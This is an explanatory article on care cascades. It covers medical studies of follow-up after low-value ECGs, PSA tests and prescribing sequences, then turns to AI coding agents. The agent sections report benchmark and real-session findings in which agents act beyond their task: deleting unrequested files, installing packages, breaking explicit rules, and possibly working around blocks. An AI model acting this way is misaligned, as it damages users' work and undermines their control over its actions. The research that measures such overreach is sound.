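*Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to cataract surgery, which replaces the clouded lens of an eye. The operation is so safe that routine testing beforehand does not improve outcomes, according to several guidelines. Some patients still have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It often gives physicians something to follow up. In earlier studies of healthy surgical patients, up to 43% of preoperative ECGs looked abnormal.

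The researchers started with a 20% sample of people in traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and selected those aged 66 or over who had a first cataract operation between July 2014 and June 2015. They left out 42,573 people with recorded heart disease, for whom an ECG might be useful, and 5,885 whose heart tests had no clear purpose. Of the 110,183 people who remained, 12,408 (11.3%) had an ECG that the records marked as preoperative.

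Three physician-researchers and two cardiologists then listed the events that could plausibly follow from an abnormal ECG. These were further heart tests, treatments, visits to heart specialists, hospital stays for heart problems and new heart diagnoses. A fixed list stops researchers from searching the records for events that happen to be more common among tested patients.

The time window was 90 days from the ECG. Untested patients had no ECG, so their window started 13 days before surgery, the average interval between ECG and surgery in the tested group. The researchers then adjusted for age, sex, race, number of chronic conditions, place of residence and a few other differences, and subtracted one rate from the other.

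| Events per 100 patients | With ECG | Without ECG | Adjusted difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart tests | 29.5 | 19.9 | 7.98 |
| Visits to heart specialists | 9.6 | 7.2 | 1.27 |
| New heart diagnoses | 10.4 | 9.2 | 1.21 |
| Treatments | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Hospital stays for heart problems | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| All events | 50.4 | 37.0 | 10.92 |

The study also reports that 15.9% of the tested patients had at least one "potential" cascade event, some of whom would have had the same care without an ECG. Untested patients had 37.0 events per 100, so about three quarters of the events in the tested group look like ordinary care for people of that age. The article does not report how many untested patients had at least one event. If their events were spread across patients as they were in the tested group, the share would be about 12%, and the ECG would have led to an event for about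 4 in every 100 patients tested.

Ganguli and colleagues give a range of 5 to 11 attributable events per 100 patients because they could not tell whether some heart tests done between the ECG and the operation were responses to the ECG. Some probably were, but others may have been further routine preparation, for instance because the first ECG would have been over 30 days old by the day of surgery. The estimate is 10.92 extra events with the unclear tests included and 5.11 without them.

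The design also pushes the higher figure up. The researchers removed every patient in the untested group who had a heart test before surgery, but they started counting tests for this group 13 days before surgery, so the count for those days had to be zero. The lower figure treats the two groups more equally, but it leaves out genuine follow-up before the operation, when many cascades may have begun, since attributable events peaked within two weeks of the ECG. The true figure is probably between the two.

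That early peak is one sign that the ECG caused some of the extra care. Another is that tested patients saw heart specialists more often for an unspecified "abnormal finding" (1.0 visits per 100 patients, compared with 0.3). Serious procedures were rare. There was about one extra cardiac catheterization, in which a physician threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart, for every 670 ECGs (0.15 per 100 patients). Such low rates are compatible with the survey in which almost every internist recalled a cascade, because a physician who orders thousands of tests will see some rare consequences.

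### What the extra care cost

The extra events cost up to $565 per tested patient, about ten times the price of the ECG. Across traditional Medicare, they cost roughly $35 million a year, in addition to $3.3 million for the ECGs.

The cost estimate is less reliable than the event count. If 10.92 extra events per 100 patients cost $565 per patient, the average event cost about $5,200, although most were tests and visits. Leaving out the unclear tests removes more than half of the events but only $6 of the $565 per patient, or about $100 per test. Most of the cost must therefore come from a small number of very expensive items, and a few unusually sick patients can change such a total greatly.

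Total Medicare spending was also $1,707 higher per tested patient, about three times the $565 cost of the listed events. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that cascades may have included kinds of care not on their list, or that the tested patients were sicker in ways the records did not show. If they were sicker, some of the $565 is also due to their health rather than the ECG.

Among the tested patients, those aged 75 to 84 had 42% higher odds of a potential cascade event than those aged 66 to 74, and each additional chronic condition raised the odds by 18%. The odds were 26% higher if a heart specialist rather than a primary care physician performed the ECG, and slightly higher in areas with more cardiologists. These figures include care that patients would have had without the ECG. Older and sicker people have more heart tests anyway, so the figures are more useful for predicting who will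 have further care than for predicting whose care the ECG will change.

Billing records also miss some of the harm. The study did not include new prescriptions, anxiety or long delays to operations. It covered only people who were still alive and enrolled in September 2015, so it would have excluded any cascade that ended in death.

### The chance of a further event

Of the 1,978 tested patients with a potential cascade event, 861 (43.5%) had one, 421 (21.3%) had two, 201 (10.2%) had three and 495 (25.0%) had four or more. From these numbers it is possible to calculate how often another event followed. If $N$ is a patient's number of events, the chance of a further event after event $k$ is

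$$P(N \ge k+1 \mid N \ge k).$$

| Events so far | Patients who reached this number | Patients who had another | Chance of another |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,978 | 1,117 | 56% |
| 2 | 1,117 | 696 | 62% |
| 3 | 696 | 495 | 71% |

It looks as if the cascade gathers momentum, with each event making the next one more likely. But the same pattern can arise when nobody's chance changes. Suppose that three quarters of the affected patients always have a 45% chance of a further event, and the other quarter, who are sicker, always have a 90% chance. After the first event, the average chance is

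$$0.75\times0.45+0.25\times0.90\approx56\%.$$

Most of the healthier patients soon drop out, so the sicker ones make up a growing share of those who remain. The average rises to 63% after the second event and 71% after the third, almost exactly as in the study.

Background care further complicates the calculation, because a patient with an existing heart complaint might have had all four events without the ECG. One decision can also produce several events. For example, a physician may order a single stress test with images of the blood flow to the heart, which the study lists as two kinds of test. The 90-day limit has the opposite effect, because it cuts off some chains before they end.

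A better test of momentum would compare these percentages with the same percentages for untested patients. If the chance of a further event rose just as steeply without an ECG, cascades would explain little of the increase. The article does not give the distribution needed for this comparison.

### Why other studies get different numbers

Two later studies used similar methods on other groups. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) examined routine ECGs, urine tests and thyroid blood tests at Medicare's annual wellness visit. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Pickering, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined veterans at low risk of heart and lung disease who had surgery through the US Veterans Health Administration.

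| Setting | First test | Extra events per 100 patients | Extra cost per patient |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before cataract surgery | ECG | 5.1 to 10.9 | up to $565 |
| Wellness visit | ECG | 6.1 | $9.62 |
| Wellness visit | Urine test | 5.4 | $7.46 |
| Wellness visit | Thyroid test | −1.0 | $0.02 |
| Veterans before surgery | ECG | 52.4 | $138.28 |
| Veterans before surgery | Chest X-ray | 61.9 | $152.08 |

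The wellness-visit study covered unusually healthy people. The researchers excluded anyone who had a relevant illness or symptom, or who had had the same test in the previous six months. This left 75,275 people, a tenth of those who had a wellness visit in 2014. In this group, an ECG led to about as many extra events as an ECG done before cataract surgery.

The costs differ so much partly because Ganguli and colleagues left hospital stays out of the wellness-visit figures and capped the most extreme costs. They estimated hospital costs separately at about $41 per person who had any of the tests, but the confidence interval runs from a saving of $50 to an extra cost of $132. Without hospital stays, the care that followed an ECG cost less than half as much as the $23 ECG, compared with ten times as much in the cataract study.

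The wellness-visit count started on the eighth day after the visit because patients often have the test a few days before or after it. But the cataract study found the most follow-up in the first two weeks, so the wellness-visit count probably missed some early follow-up.

The confidence interval for the thyroid result (−1.7 to −0.3) is entirely below zero. A normal thyroid test may have spared some people a later test. The tested and untested groups may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. In that case, the ECG and urine results could be wrong by a similar amount, but most of the effect would remain.

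The figure for veterans, 52.4, is roughly five to ten times the figure for cataract patients, but this doesn't mean an ECG is that much more likely to harm a veteran. The veterans' extra care was mostly repeat tests, follow-up imaging and follow-up visits, with few invasive procedures. The cataract study also counted repeat ECGs, but the only visits it counted were to heart specialists. The veterans' study used a wider definition of follow-up visits, which probably explains part of the gap, and it also covered many other kinds of surgery.

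How common a cascade appears can depend on a single item on the list of what counts as one. Physician's Weekly summarizes a Canadian study by Bouck and colleagues of low-risk patients at annual health examinations. Within 180 days of a Papanicolaou test, which screens for cervical cancer, an extra 52.8 patients per 100 had a follow-up Papanicolaou test. Only 0.84 per 100 had a colposcopy, a closer examination of the cervix, so the cascade would look rare if the list included only colposcopies.

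### Prostate tests with and without a comparison group

The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test is a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. US guidelines recommend against it for men aged 70 or over. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* covers 995,442 men of that age in private Medicare plans, 384,058 of whom had the test. Of the men tested, 62.8% had at least one follow-up service. Half (50.1%) had another PSA test, 5.5% had a biopsy, 4.5% had imaging and 2.4% had prostate surgery. The follow-up cost $22.0 million, about $6 for every $1 spent on the first tests, and two thirds of that $22.0 million went to surgery.

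These figures do not subtract the care that untested men received. A second PSA test within a year may be the next annual test, and some of the cancers would have been found without screening. The $6 therefore covers care that followed the test, including some that the test did not cause.

The study did use a comparison group for total health care. It compared how much each group's annual spending changed, a method known as difference-in-differences:

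$$\$5{,}980-\$6{,}290=-\$310.$$

Spending rose by $5,980 among tested men and by $6,290 among untested men, so the test was associated with a $310 smaller increase, and with about one fewer visit a year. The tested men were probably healthier in ways that the statistical adjustment did not capture, since the test is unlikely to have saved that much money.

This result does not rule out a cascade either. The $22.0 million comes to about $57 per tested man, while the average man's care cost over $18,000 a year. A $57 effect would be very hard to detect in total spending, especially if the groups differ by hundreds of dollars for other reasons. Looking at a list of prostate-related services is a much better way to detect it.

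Pickering, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing Among Veterans*, used such a list along with a comparison group. They studied 300,393 men aged 75 or over who could get care through both the veterans' system and Medicare. They used a six-month window, long enough to schedule an operation but short enough to limit unrelated urology visits. Men tested in the veterans' system had 31.2 extra services per 100 men, at an extra cost of $24.50 per man. Men tested through Medicare had 39.3 extra services per 100, at an extra cost of $35.90 per man.

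Men tested in the veterans' system had 12.3 extra repeat PSA tests per 100 men, far below the 50.1% of men in the private plans who had another test. A six-month window misses most annual repeats, and comparing the tested men with untested men removes some of the rest. The 12.3 may still be too high because the untested men, by definition, had no PSA test in the first half of the fiscal year, and for many of them part or all of the six-month window fell in that period.

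About half of the repeat tests after a Medicare test took place in the veterans' system. Pickering and colleagues suggest that physicians there may have been checking an abnormal result, or may not have known about the first test. A repeat by a physician who did not know about the first test is duplication and should not be counted as a cascade, but billing records can't distinguish it from a repeat done to check an abnormal result.

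Some recent studies follow individual findings instead of comparing groups. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* (2025) identifies 36 people whose scans showed something that needed follow-up. Fifteen are known to have had it, and three of them had surgery. The link between scan and follow-up is much clearer here than in billing records. The total cost was 44,988 Swiss francs, or 197 francs per scan, but one person with a liver lesion accounted for 35,208 francs. Without that person, the average would have been about 43 francs.

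*Evaluating the Total Healthcare Cost of Inappropriately Ordered Thyroid Ultrasounds* (2025) estimates that 546 unnecessary ultrasounds led to 56 biopsies and 22 thyroid operations. The biopsies and operations cost about $360,000, compared with $216,000 for the ultrasounds. The study applied rates from the larger group of patients to which the 546 belonged, rather than counting what happened to those 546. If the larger group included people with good reasons for an ultrasound, the estimate is probably too high, because those people would be more likely to need biopsies and surgery.

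### Which drug came first

For prescribing cascades, researchers often use prescription sequence symmetry analysis, which was also used in the study of calcium channel blockers and loop diuretics. The analysis includes only patients who started both drugs.

If use of the two drugs is unrelated, patients who take both should start either one first about equally often. *The performance of sequence symmetry analysis as a tool for post-market surveillance* illustrates this with a simulated population of one million, in which 20% start drug A and 20% start drug B at random. By chance, 40,000 people (4%) start both, and about half of them start A first.

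Now suppose that, in real records, 600 patients started the second drug after the first and 300 started it before. The crude sequence ratio is $600/300=2$. But if the second drug was becoming more popular during those years, more patients would have started it later in any case. Researchers therefore calculate the ratio they would expect from such trends alone. Hendrix, Yasar and colleagues (2024), in *Prescription Sequence Symmetry Analysis (PSSA) to assess prescribing cascades*, explain how. For each day $m$, let $I_m$ be the number of people who start the first drug, and let $A_m$ and $B_m$ be the numbers of people in the whole population who start the second drug after and before that day. The probability that the second drug comes later by chance is

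$$P_a=\frac{\sum_m I_m A_m}{\sum_m I_m(A_m+B_m)},$$

and the expected ratio is $P_a/(1-P_a)$. If $P_a$ is 6/11, the expected ratio is 1.2, and the adjusted ratio is

$$\frac{2}{1.2}\approx1.67.$$

Trends alone would have produced $300\times1.2=360$ patients who started the second drug after the first. There were 600, so at most about 240 of them, or 40%, started it because of the first drug. As with attributable events, the method does not identify which 240.

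Hendrix and colleagues demonstrate the method on ACE inhibitors, a group of blood pressure drugs that can cause a dry cough, using records from over 600 Dutch pharmacies. They counted 15,121 patients who started a cough medicine after an ACE inhibitor and 5,192 who started it before. The expected ratio was 1.13 and the adjusted ratio 2.59. They then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Cough medicine after | Cough medicine before | Adjusted ratio |
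|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main analysis | 15,121 | 5,192 | 2.59 |
| Check 6 months of history for earlier use, instead of 12 | 22,357 | 7,452 | 2.73 |
| Allow up to 6 months between the two drugs, instead of 12 | 10,699 | 5,683 | 1.80 |
| Allow a 6-month gap in the supply of whichever drug came first, instead of 4 | 15,469 | 6,787 | 2.07 |
| Drop the minimum of 7 days between the two drugs | 15,478 | 5,481 | 2.52 |

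The limit on gaps in supply is meant to ensure that patients are still taking the first drug when they start the second. Hendrix and colleagues attribute the lower ratio under the looser limit to unrelated prescriptions. But the limit also seems to favor pairs in which the ACE inhibitor comes first. People usually take an ACE inhibitor for years, so a cough medicine can follow at any time in the next twelve months and still count. They take cough medicine for days or weeks, so an ACE inhibitor has to follow within about four or five months. This would explain why allowing a longer gap increased the "before" group by 31% and the "after" group by only 2%.

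If this reading is correct, two unrelated drugs could produce a ratio well above 1, and 2.59 overstates the effect. But the ratio stays above 1 in every version, and cough is a well-established side effect of these drugs.

Hendrix and colleagues cite a test on 165 drug pairs in which the method detected 61% of true side effects and correctly cleared 93% of the other pairs. As with medical tests, the share of false alarms depends on the base rate. If one in ten screened pairs were a true side effect, about half of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. The method is therefore safer for checking a suspected cascade than for searching thousands of pairs.

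### What the order of prescriptions can't show

Because each patient serves as their own comparison, stable characteristics such as sex and genes do not distort the result much, but changes over time can. As patients age and their illnesses progress, a drug for a later stage of a disease will tend to follow a drug for an earlier stage even if neither causes harm. The illness behind the first prescription may itself lead to the second, or the first drug may have been prescribed for early symptoms of the condition that the second drug later treats.

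In the Dutch records, for example, the adjusted ratio for erectile dysfunction drugs was 1.74 for patients whose only relevant heart or blood pressure drug was an ACE inhibitor, 2.18 for those taking two kinds of these drugs, and 2.81 for those taking three or more. The ratio may rise because the drugs add to one another's side effects. But people who take three are probably sicker, and diseased arteries can cause erectile dysfunction without any drug.

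Dose can help separate these explanations. *Dose-dependent relationships in potential prescribing cascades* (2026) treats a link as dose-dependent only if the adjusted ratio rises at higher doses and the confidence intervals do not overlap. This makes a chance result less likely, though sicker patients may also need higher doses. Growdon and colleagues repeated their analysis of loop diuretics and urinary drugs after excluding patients who already had a urinary diagnosis, because physicians who know of such a problem may prescribe differently.

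A change in who provides the care can matter just as much. *Prescribing cascades potentially associated with harms* (2026) applies the method to people before and after they move into long-term care, where new staff may notice symptoms that nobody had treated at home. *Occurrence of Potential Prescribing Cascades After Hospital Discharge* (2026) follows patients for 12 months after they leave the hospital. For 17 suspected cascades, the share of patients who started the second drug ranged from zero to 12.3%. When patients started a cough medicine after an ACE inhibitor, someone outside the hospital prescribed it in over 90% of cases, so the hospital physician might never have heard about the cough.

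The 12.3% has the same weakness as the 15.9% in the cataract study, because it includes patients who would have started the second drug anyway. If the adjusted ratio for that pair were 1.67, as in the example above, only about 5% of patients would have started the second drug because of the first.

Prescription records don't include the reason for each prescription, so the same two entries appear whether a physician deliberately treated a known side effect or mistook it for a new illness. *Characterising prescribing cascades in older community-dwelling adults attending general practice* (2026) addresses this by having a general practitioner and a pharmacist independently review the suspected cases. Among 710 older Dutch patients who started a drug known to set off one of nine important cascades, the study identified 21 cascades in 18 people (2.5%) within a year. The estimate is imprecise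 because there were so few cases, and it covers only nine pairs of drugs.

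## How often agents overreach, and how their cascades could be counted

Researchers have measured how often AI agents act outside the scope of their task. Such an action can be the unneeded first step of a cascade, so these rates give a rough idea of how often cascades could begin. No study of AI agents has compared what happens after a first step with what would have happened anyway, as the cataract study did for patients.

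### Out-of-scope actions in tests

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the user's request did not authorize it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive file. The researchers' benchmark, Overeager-Bench, has 500 scenarios with harmless requests. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. The researchers wrote rules in advance, called traps, that a program uses to detect actions such as deleting the backup. They accepted a scenario only if a script imitating a reckless agent triggered more traps than one imitating a cautious agent.

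The experiment covered 15 combinations of agent program and model, with about 7,500 runs in total. On average, agents triggered a trap in 10.8% of runs. A person checked 50 of the verdicts and found that the rules had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of the runs the rules flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate almost twice as high, 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Its test is designed to provoke overreach. It runs every type of scenario a minimum number of times, then favors the types in which the agent has already overreached. Each scenario also includes one or two small nudges toward overreach. The test counts any file the agent adds or removes unasked, even if the user would have accepted the change. The paper therefore calls its figure an elicitation rate and warns that ordinary work would produce a lower one.

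Both benchmarks tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same four agent programs, with very different results:

| Agent program | Overeager-Bench | SNARE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands was the most restrained program in one benchmark and the least restrained in the other. SNARE's wider counting rule may explain part of the jump, since it counts an agent as overeager for leaving a scratch file behind, even if the agent triggers no trap. The two studies also configured the agents differently. Both papers conclude that the program around the model affects overreach more than the model does, but their rankings differ so much on which program is worst that neither is a safe guide to choosing one.

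*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 measures of misbehavior across about 7,400 coding tasks. The highest figure, 98.5%, is the share of runs in which one agent failed to read files it needed or read files it did not need, neither of which changes anything. The figures for actual changes are lower. When the task was to add, move or delete files, agents deleted something they had not been asked to delete in 3.5% to 24% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Some of these deletions were plain mistakes, such as removing the wrong file when asked to find the one that did not belong in a folder. When the task was only to run or test a function, agents made unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, in up to 53% of runs. The models date from 2025, so current agents may do better.

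Agents also sometimes keep using a tool that has just failed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one fault per run, such as a timeout or a plausible but wrong result. After the fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the kind of fault. They made three or more identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of runs, so most were trying variations. Kraishan did not measure repetition in runs without a fault, and some tasks presumably need three such calls anyway, so it is unclear how much of the repetition the fault caused.

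### Overreach in real coding sessions

Lim and Neo (2026) tried to make tests more lifelike in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway. A second model then played the user and steered the session toward a situation where the agent could overstep. Using three such situations and three agent models produced 900 audits. Another model rated how far the agent went beyond the user's instructions and how serious the effects were, on a scale from 1 to 10.

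The average scores were 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.53 for Kimi K3, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score, 1. The situation affected the score more than the model did. These scores don't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use either. Lim and Neo chose situations that would tempt the agent, which raises the scores, but in some audits the opportunity to overstep never arose, which lowers them.

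The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 10.2% of these, the agent had gone beyond the request on its own initiative, for instance by changing code when the developer had only asked a question. That is about 1,640 episodes, or 8 per 100 sessions.

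The true rate is probably higher, because developers sometimes undo an unwanted change without comment, and the logs don't record it. The agent broke an explicit rule in 38.3% of episodes. Some of these episodes also belong to the first group, and some of the violations were also out-of-scope actions.

Most of this trouble was minor. About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or roughly one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. This rate is very rough, because the model that labeled severity agreed with human experts in only 64% of the cases they checked.

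Tallies of reported incidents, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's, can't provide even a rough rate because nobody knows how many runs took place without an incident. A tally may rise because agents are misbehaving more often, because more people are using them, or because more users are reporting what goes wrong.

Tang and colleagues also found that episodes tend to recur within a project. After a session with an episode, the next session had one too in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. One episode may have led to the next, but some projects are also harder for agents than others, and those would be more likely to have episodes in both sessions. The rising chance of a further event among cataract patients had the same two possible explanations.

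### Why agents press on

Developers have described this tendency in their own models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that its model Kimi K3 shows "excessive proactiveness" when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request. According to Lim and Neo, the company suspects that training on long tasks is the cause. In its *Kimi K3* announcement, Moonshot AI also advertises the model's ability to work through long engineering sessions with minimal human oversight, and the same persistence may well explain both this ability and the overreach.

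Training could have this effect. Suppose a model practices on long tasks and earns a reward whenever the final result passes certain tests. A run earns nothing if it stops at the first obstacle, or if it stops to ask permission in an environment with no user to answer. A run that gets past the obstacle can earn the full reward even if it changes something unrelated along the way, unless the tests check for that. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that current rewards may favor working code and finished tasks because these are easier to measure than respect for a developer's constraints.

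More deliberation before acting does not seem to fix this. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, with ordinary models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat the result as a problem and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but they recovered no more often. Three pairs are too few to support a general rule.

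Agents can also overreach more often when their instructions don't state what they are allowed to do. Qu and colleagues tested this with 76 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included such a statement. Claude Code running on GLM-4.6 never overreached with the statement, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

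The usual effect is probably much smaller. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand, and when they randomly varied several other features of the scenarios, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Results from the small set were also unstable. In a repeat with a different random seed, the 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 fell to 6.6%.

Clearer instructions would not prevent every case. In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, unclear instructions were a cause of 15.4% of all episodes, while the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received was a cause of 36.5%. The cause labels reveal little about why overreach in particular happens, since two thirds of those episodes are simply labelled "scope overreach".

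### What these rates leave out

These figures don't measure whether one action caused the next. An agent that deletes five unrelated files with one command has overreached badly, but there is no cascade if nothing breaks and nobody has to repair anything. A cascade can also consist entirely of permitted steps. An agent with permission to edit a whole program can break one module while fixing another, and then break a third, all within the scope of its task, and Overeager-Bench would record no overreach.

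To identify a cascade, researchers need to know what the agent would have done without the first intervention. Counting the actions in each run would not be enough, since a long run may not be a cascade.

### Continuing a run with and without the intervention

Unlike patients, agents can be copied exactly. Researchers could pause a run at the first intervention and save the files, the transcript and the number of steps remaining. They could then continue the run from that point many times, making the intervention in half of the continuations and omitting it in the rest. Over a fixed number of steps in each continuation, they would count the actions that change something, such as edits, deletions and orders.

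Let $Y_i$ be the number of such actions after the intervention in the $i$-th continuation that includes it, and $Y'_i$ the number over the same steps in the $i$-th continuation without it. With $m$ continuations of each kind, the number of attributable events is

$$D=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}Y_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}Y'_i.$$

Work the task requires anyway appears in both averages and cancels out. The billing studies use the same subtraction, but the comparison group here is much better because both sets of continuations start from an identical state. Researchers would still have to decide in advance which actions count and how many steps to follow. They should also choose the starting points by a fixed rule, such as the first triggered trap in each run, because runs picked only for ending badly would be an unusual group.

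Suppose the agent makes 6.1 changes on average over the next 30 steps with the intervention and 3.9 without it, so that $D=2.2$. Agents vary a lot from run to run, so a few continuations would not be enough. If the count has a standard deviation of 3 in both groups, the standard error of $D$ is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}},$$

which is 1.9 with five continuations of each kind, 0.95 with twenty and 0.3 with two hundred. With five, a difference of 2.2 could easily be chance. Kraishan's results show how much runs can vary. Two runs of the same task with the same model, both without any fault, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

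The hardest part is deciding what "without the intervention" means. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues against removing a step, because this puts the system in a situation unlike those it normally encounters. It argues for letting the agent choose again from the same point instead. But *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) notes that at some points an agent makes the same choice every time, which leaves nothing to compare. Researchers then have to substitute a different action and actually run it.

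In an action cascade, the substitute could be a harmless action, such as listing the files in a folder. But the agent may make the original change one step later. The two groups would then differ only by a short delay, and $D$ would be close to zero even if the change does great harm. Blocking the change for the rest of the run would prevent this, but the agent may treat the block as another obstacle to get around. A correction cascade is easier to test because the critic can skip one intervention and remain free to intervene later. The researchers would count its later interventions in both groups.

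The method also needs an environment that can be copied exactly. This is possible for a folder of code or a simulated shop, but not for a supplier's live website, where repeating a run would place another real order. Results from a simulation would apply to live systems only if the simulated services fail and respond similarly.

### Experiments that come close

Kraishan made a simple version of this comparison by subtracting the average length of runs without a fault from the average length of runs with one. A timeout added 0.53 steps on average, a wrong result 0.56, a missing tool 1.47 and a renamed parameter 1.85. These added steps are close to attributable events, but they include steps that only read information, and the first event was a fault the researcher introduced, not an intervention. The experiment stopped every run after 15 tool calls, and between 25% and 32% of the runs with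 a fault reached that limit, so faults probably add somewhat more steps than these averages show.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results, replays the search from the same point, and attributes later differences to the missing document. *CHILL-Harness* (2026) sets out assumptions under which comparing paired runs that continue from a saved point gives an unbiased estimate of an effect.

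*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is the closest precedent. It uses a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. To return to an earlier moment in a failed run, the program repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original exactly. A second model then suggests a replacement for one of the agent's actions, and the agent continues from there five times with the new action and five times with the original one. Canale and Soulis call the second group a placebo, because an agent may succeed on another attempt without any help.

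On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the placebo. This shows that paired continuations can measure the effect of a single intervention. But Canale and Soulis counted completed tasks, not later interventions. In the part of their experiment with a live supervisor, each run allowed only one intervention, so no correction cascade could form. They also kept only runs that usually ended the same way when restarted. A study of cascades would need the unpredictable runs too.

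Nobody appears to have used paired continuations to count the further interventions that one intervention causes, so this measure is still only a proposal.

### How long a chain would be

Let $R$ be the mean number of further interventions that each intervention directly causes. The first intervention causes $R$ others on average, these cause $R^2$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected length of the whole chain, including the first intervention, is

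$$1+R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}.$$

An $R$ of 0.5 gives an average chain of 2 interventions, and an $R$ of 0.9 gives 10. A small reduction in $R$ matters most when $R$ is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average chain to 5, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 only shortens the chain to about 1.7. If $R$ is 1 or more, the expected length is infinite, although in practice a limit on steps or money would end the run.

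Most chains can be short even when the average length is high. If the number of interventions that each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the chance that an intervention causes no others is $e^{-R}$. With $R=0.9$, 41% of chains would end with the first intervention, and a minority of very long chains would raise the average to 10. Someone who watched only a few runs could easily conclude that cascades were rare.

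The paired continuations do not measure $R$ directly. An intervention may cause a second one, which causes a third, and $D$ includes both. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* makes a similar distinction between the direct effect of a step and its total effect, which includes changes in what the agent later decides to do. If $D$ counts only interventions and the continuations are long enough to capture the whole chain, then

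$$D=R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{R}{1-R},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

If the 2.2 extra changes in the example were all interventions, $R$ would be $2.2/3.2$, or about 0.69, and the average chain would have 3.2 interventions. Anyone who mistook 2.2 for $R$ would wrongly conclude that the cascade would keep growing.

These formulas assume that $R$ stays the same throughout a chain and from one task to the next, but real tasks surely differ. Suppose $R$ is 0.1 in half of all tasks and 0.9 in the other half. The average $R$ of 0.5 would suggest chains of 2 interventions. But chains average 1.1 interventions in the first group and 10 in the second, so the true average is about 5.6. Researchers would therefore need separate estimates for different kinds of task. The formulas also assume that each intervention causes further ones independently of the rest, which may be wrong if two repairs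 affect the same file.

Stopping the count too early makes cascades look shorter than they are. *FoE* (2026), which models how errors multiply in a model's written reasoning, uses the same sum but stops it after a fixed number of steps. With $R=0.9$, the average chain is 10 interventions long, but stopping after ten rounds of further interventions gives an average of 6.9. A limit of three interventions per task, as in the critic study, would hide most of the difference between a moderate $R$ and a dangerous one.

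$D$ can also be negative, because a good repair may save the agent several later changes, much as a normal thyroid test may have spared some patients another test. The formula for $R$ does not apply in that case, because an intervention can't cause a negative number of others. A negative $D$ would still show that the intervention tends to prevent further work.

Similar calculations exist for other problems in AI. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) derives the expression $1/(1-R)$ theoretically, without measurements, for agents that create further agents and pass on their authority to act. *EVOMAL* (2026) estimates a reproduction number, the counterpart of $R$ in epidemiology, for harmful material in the reusable skills that coding agents write for themselves. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits an infection model to errors that spread between agents, and *From Local Errors to System Failures*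 (2026) predicts such spread from how individual agents respond to errors. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates the first bad course of action from its spread and from recovery.

None of this work counts interventions that lead to further ones. The quickest way to get a first estimate of $R$ is probably to let the supervisor in an environment like the one in *ReplayRCA* intervene as often as its rules require, then compare its later interventions with and without the first.

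## What interrupts cascades in medicine

Clinicians can interrupt a care cascade by skipping the first test, putting a finding in context, waiting before treating, setting a date to reconsider a treatment, or withdrawing a drug that the patient no longer needs. Most trials of these practices measured the use of services, such as tests and prescriptions, or health outcomes, such as complications and deaths, rather than the number of cascades. Service use and health outcomes often changed independently, with one changing while the other did not.

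### Leaving out the first test

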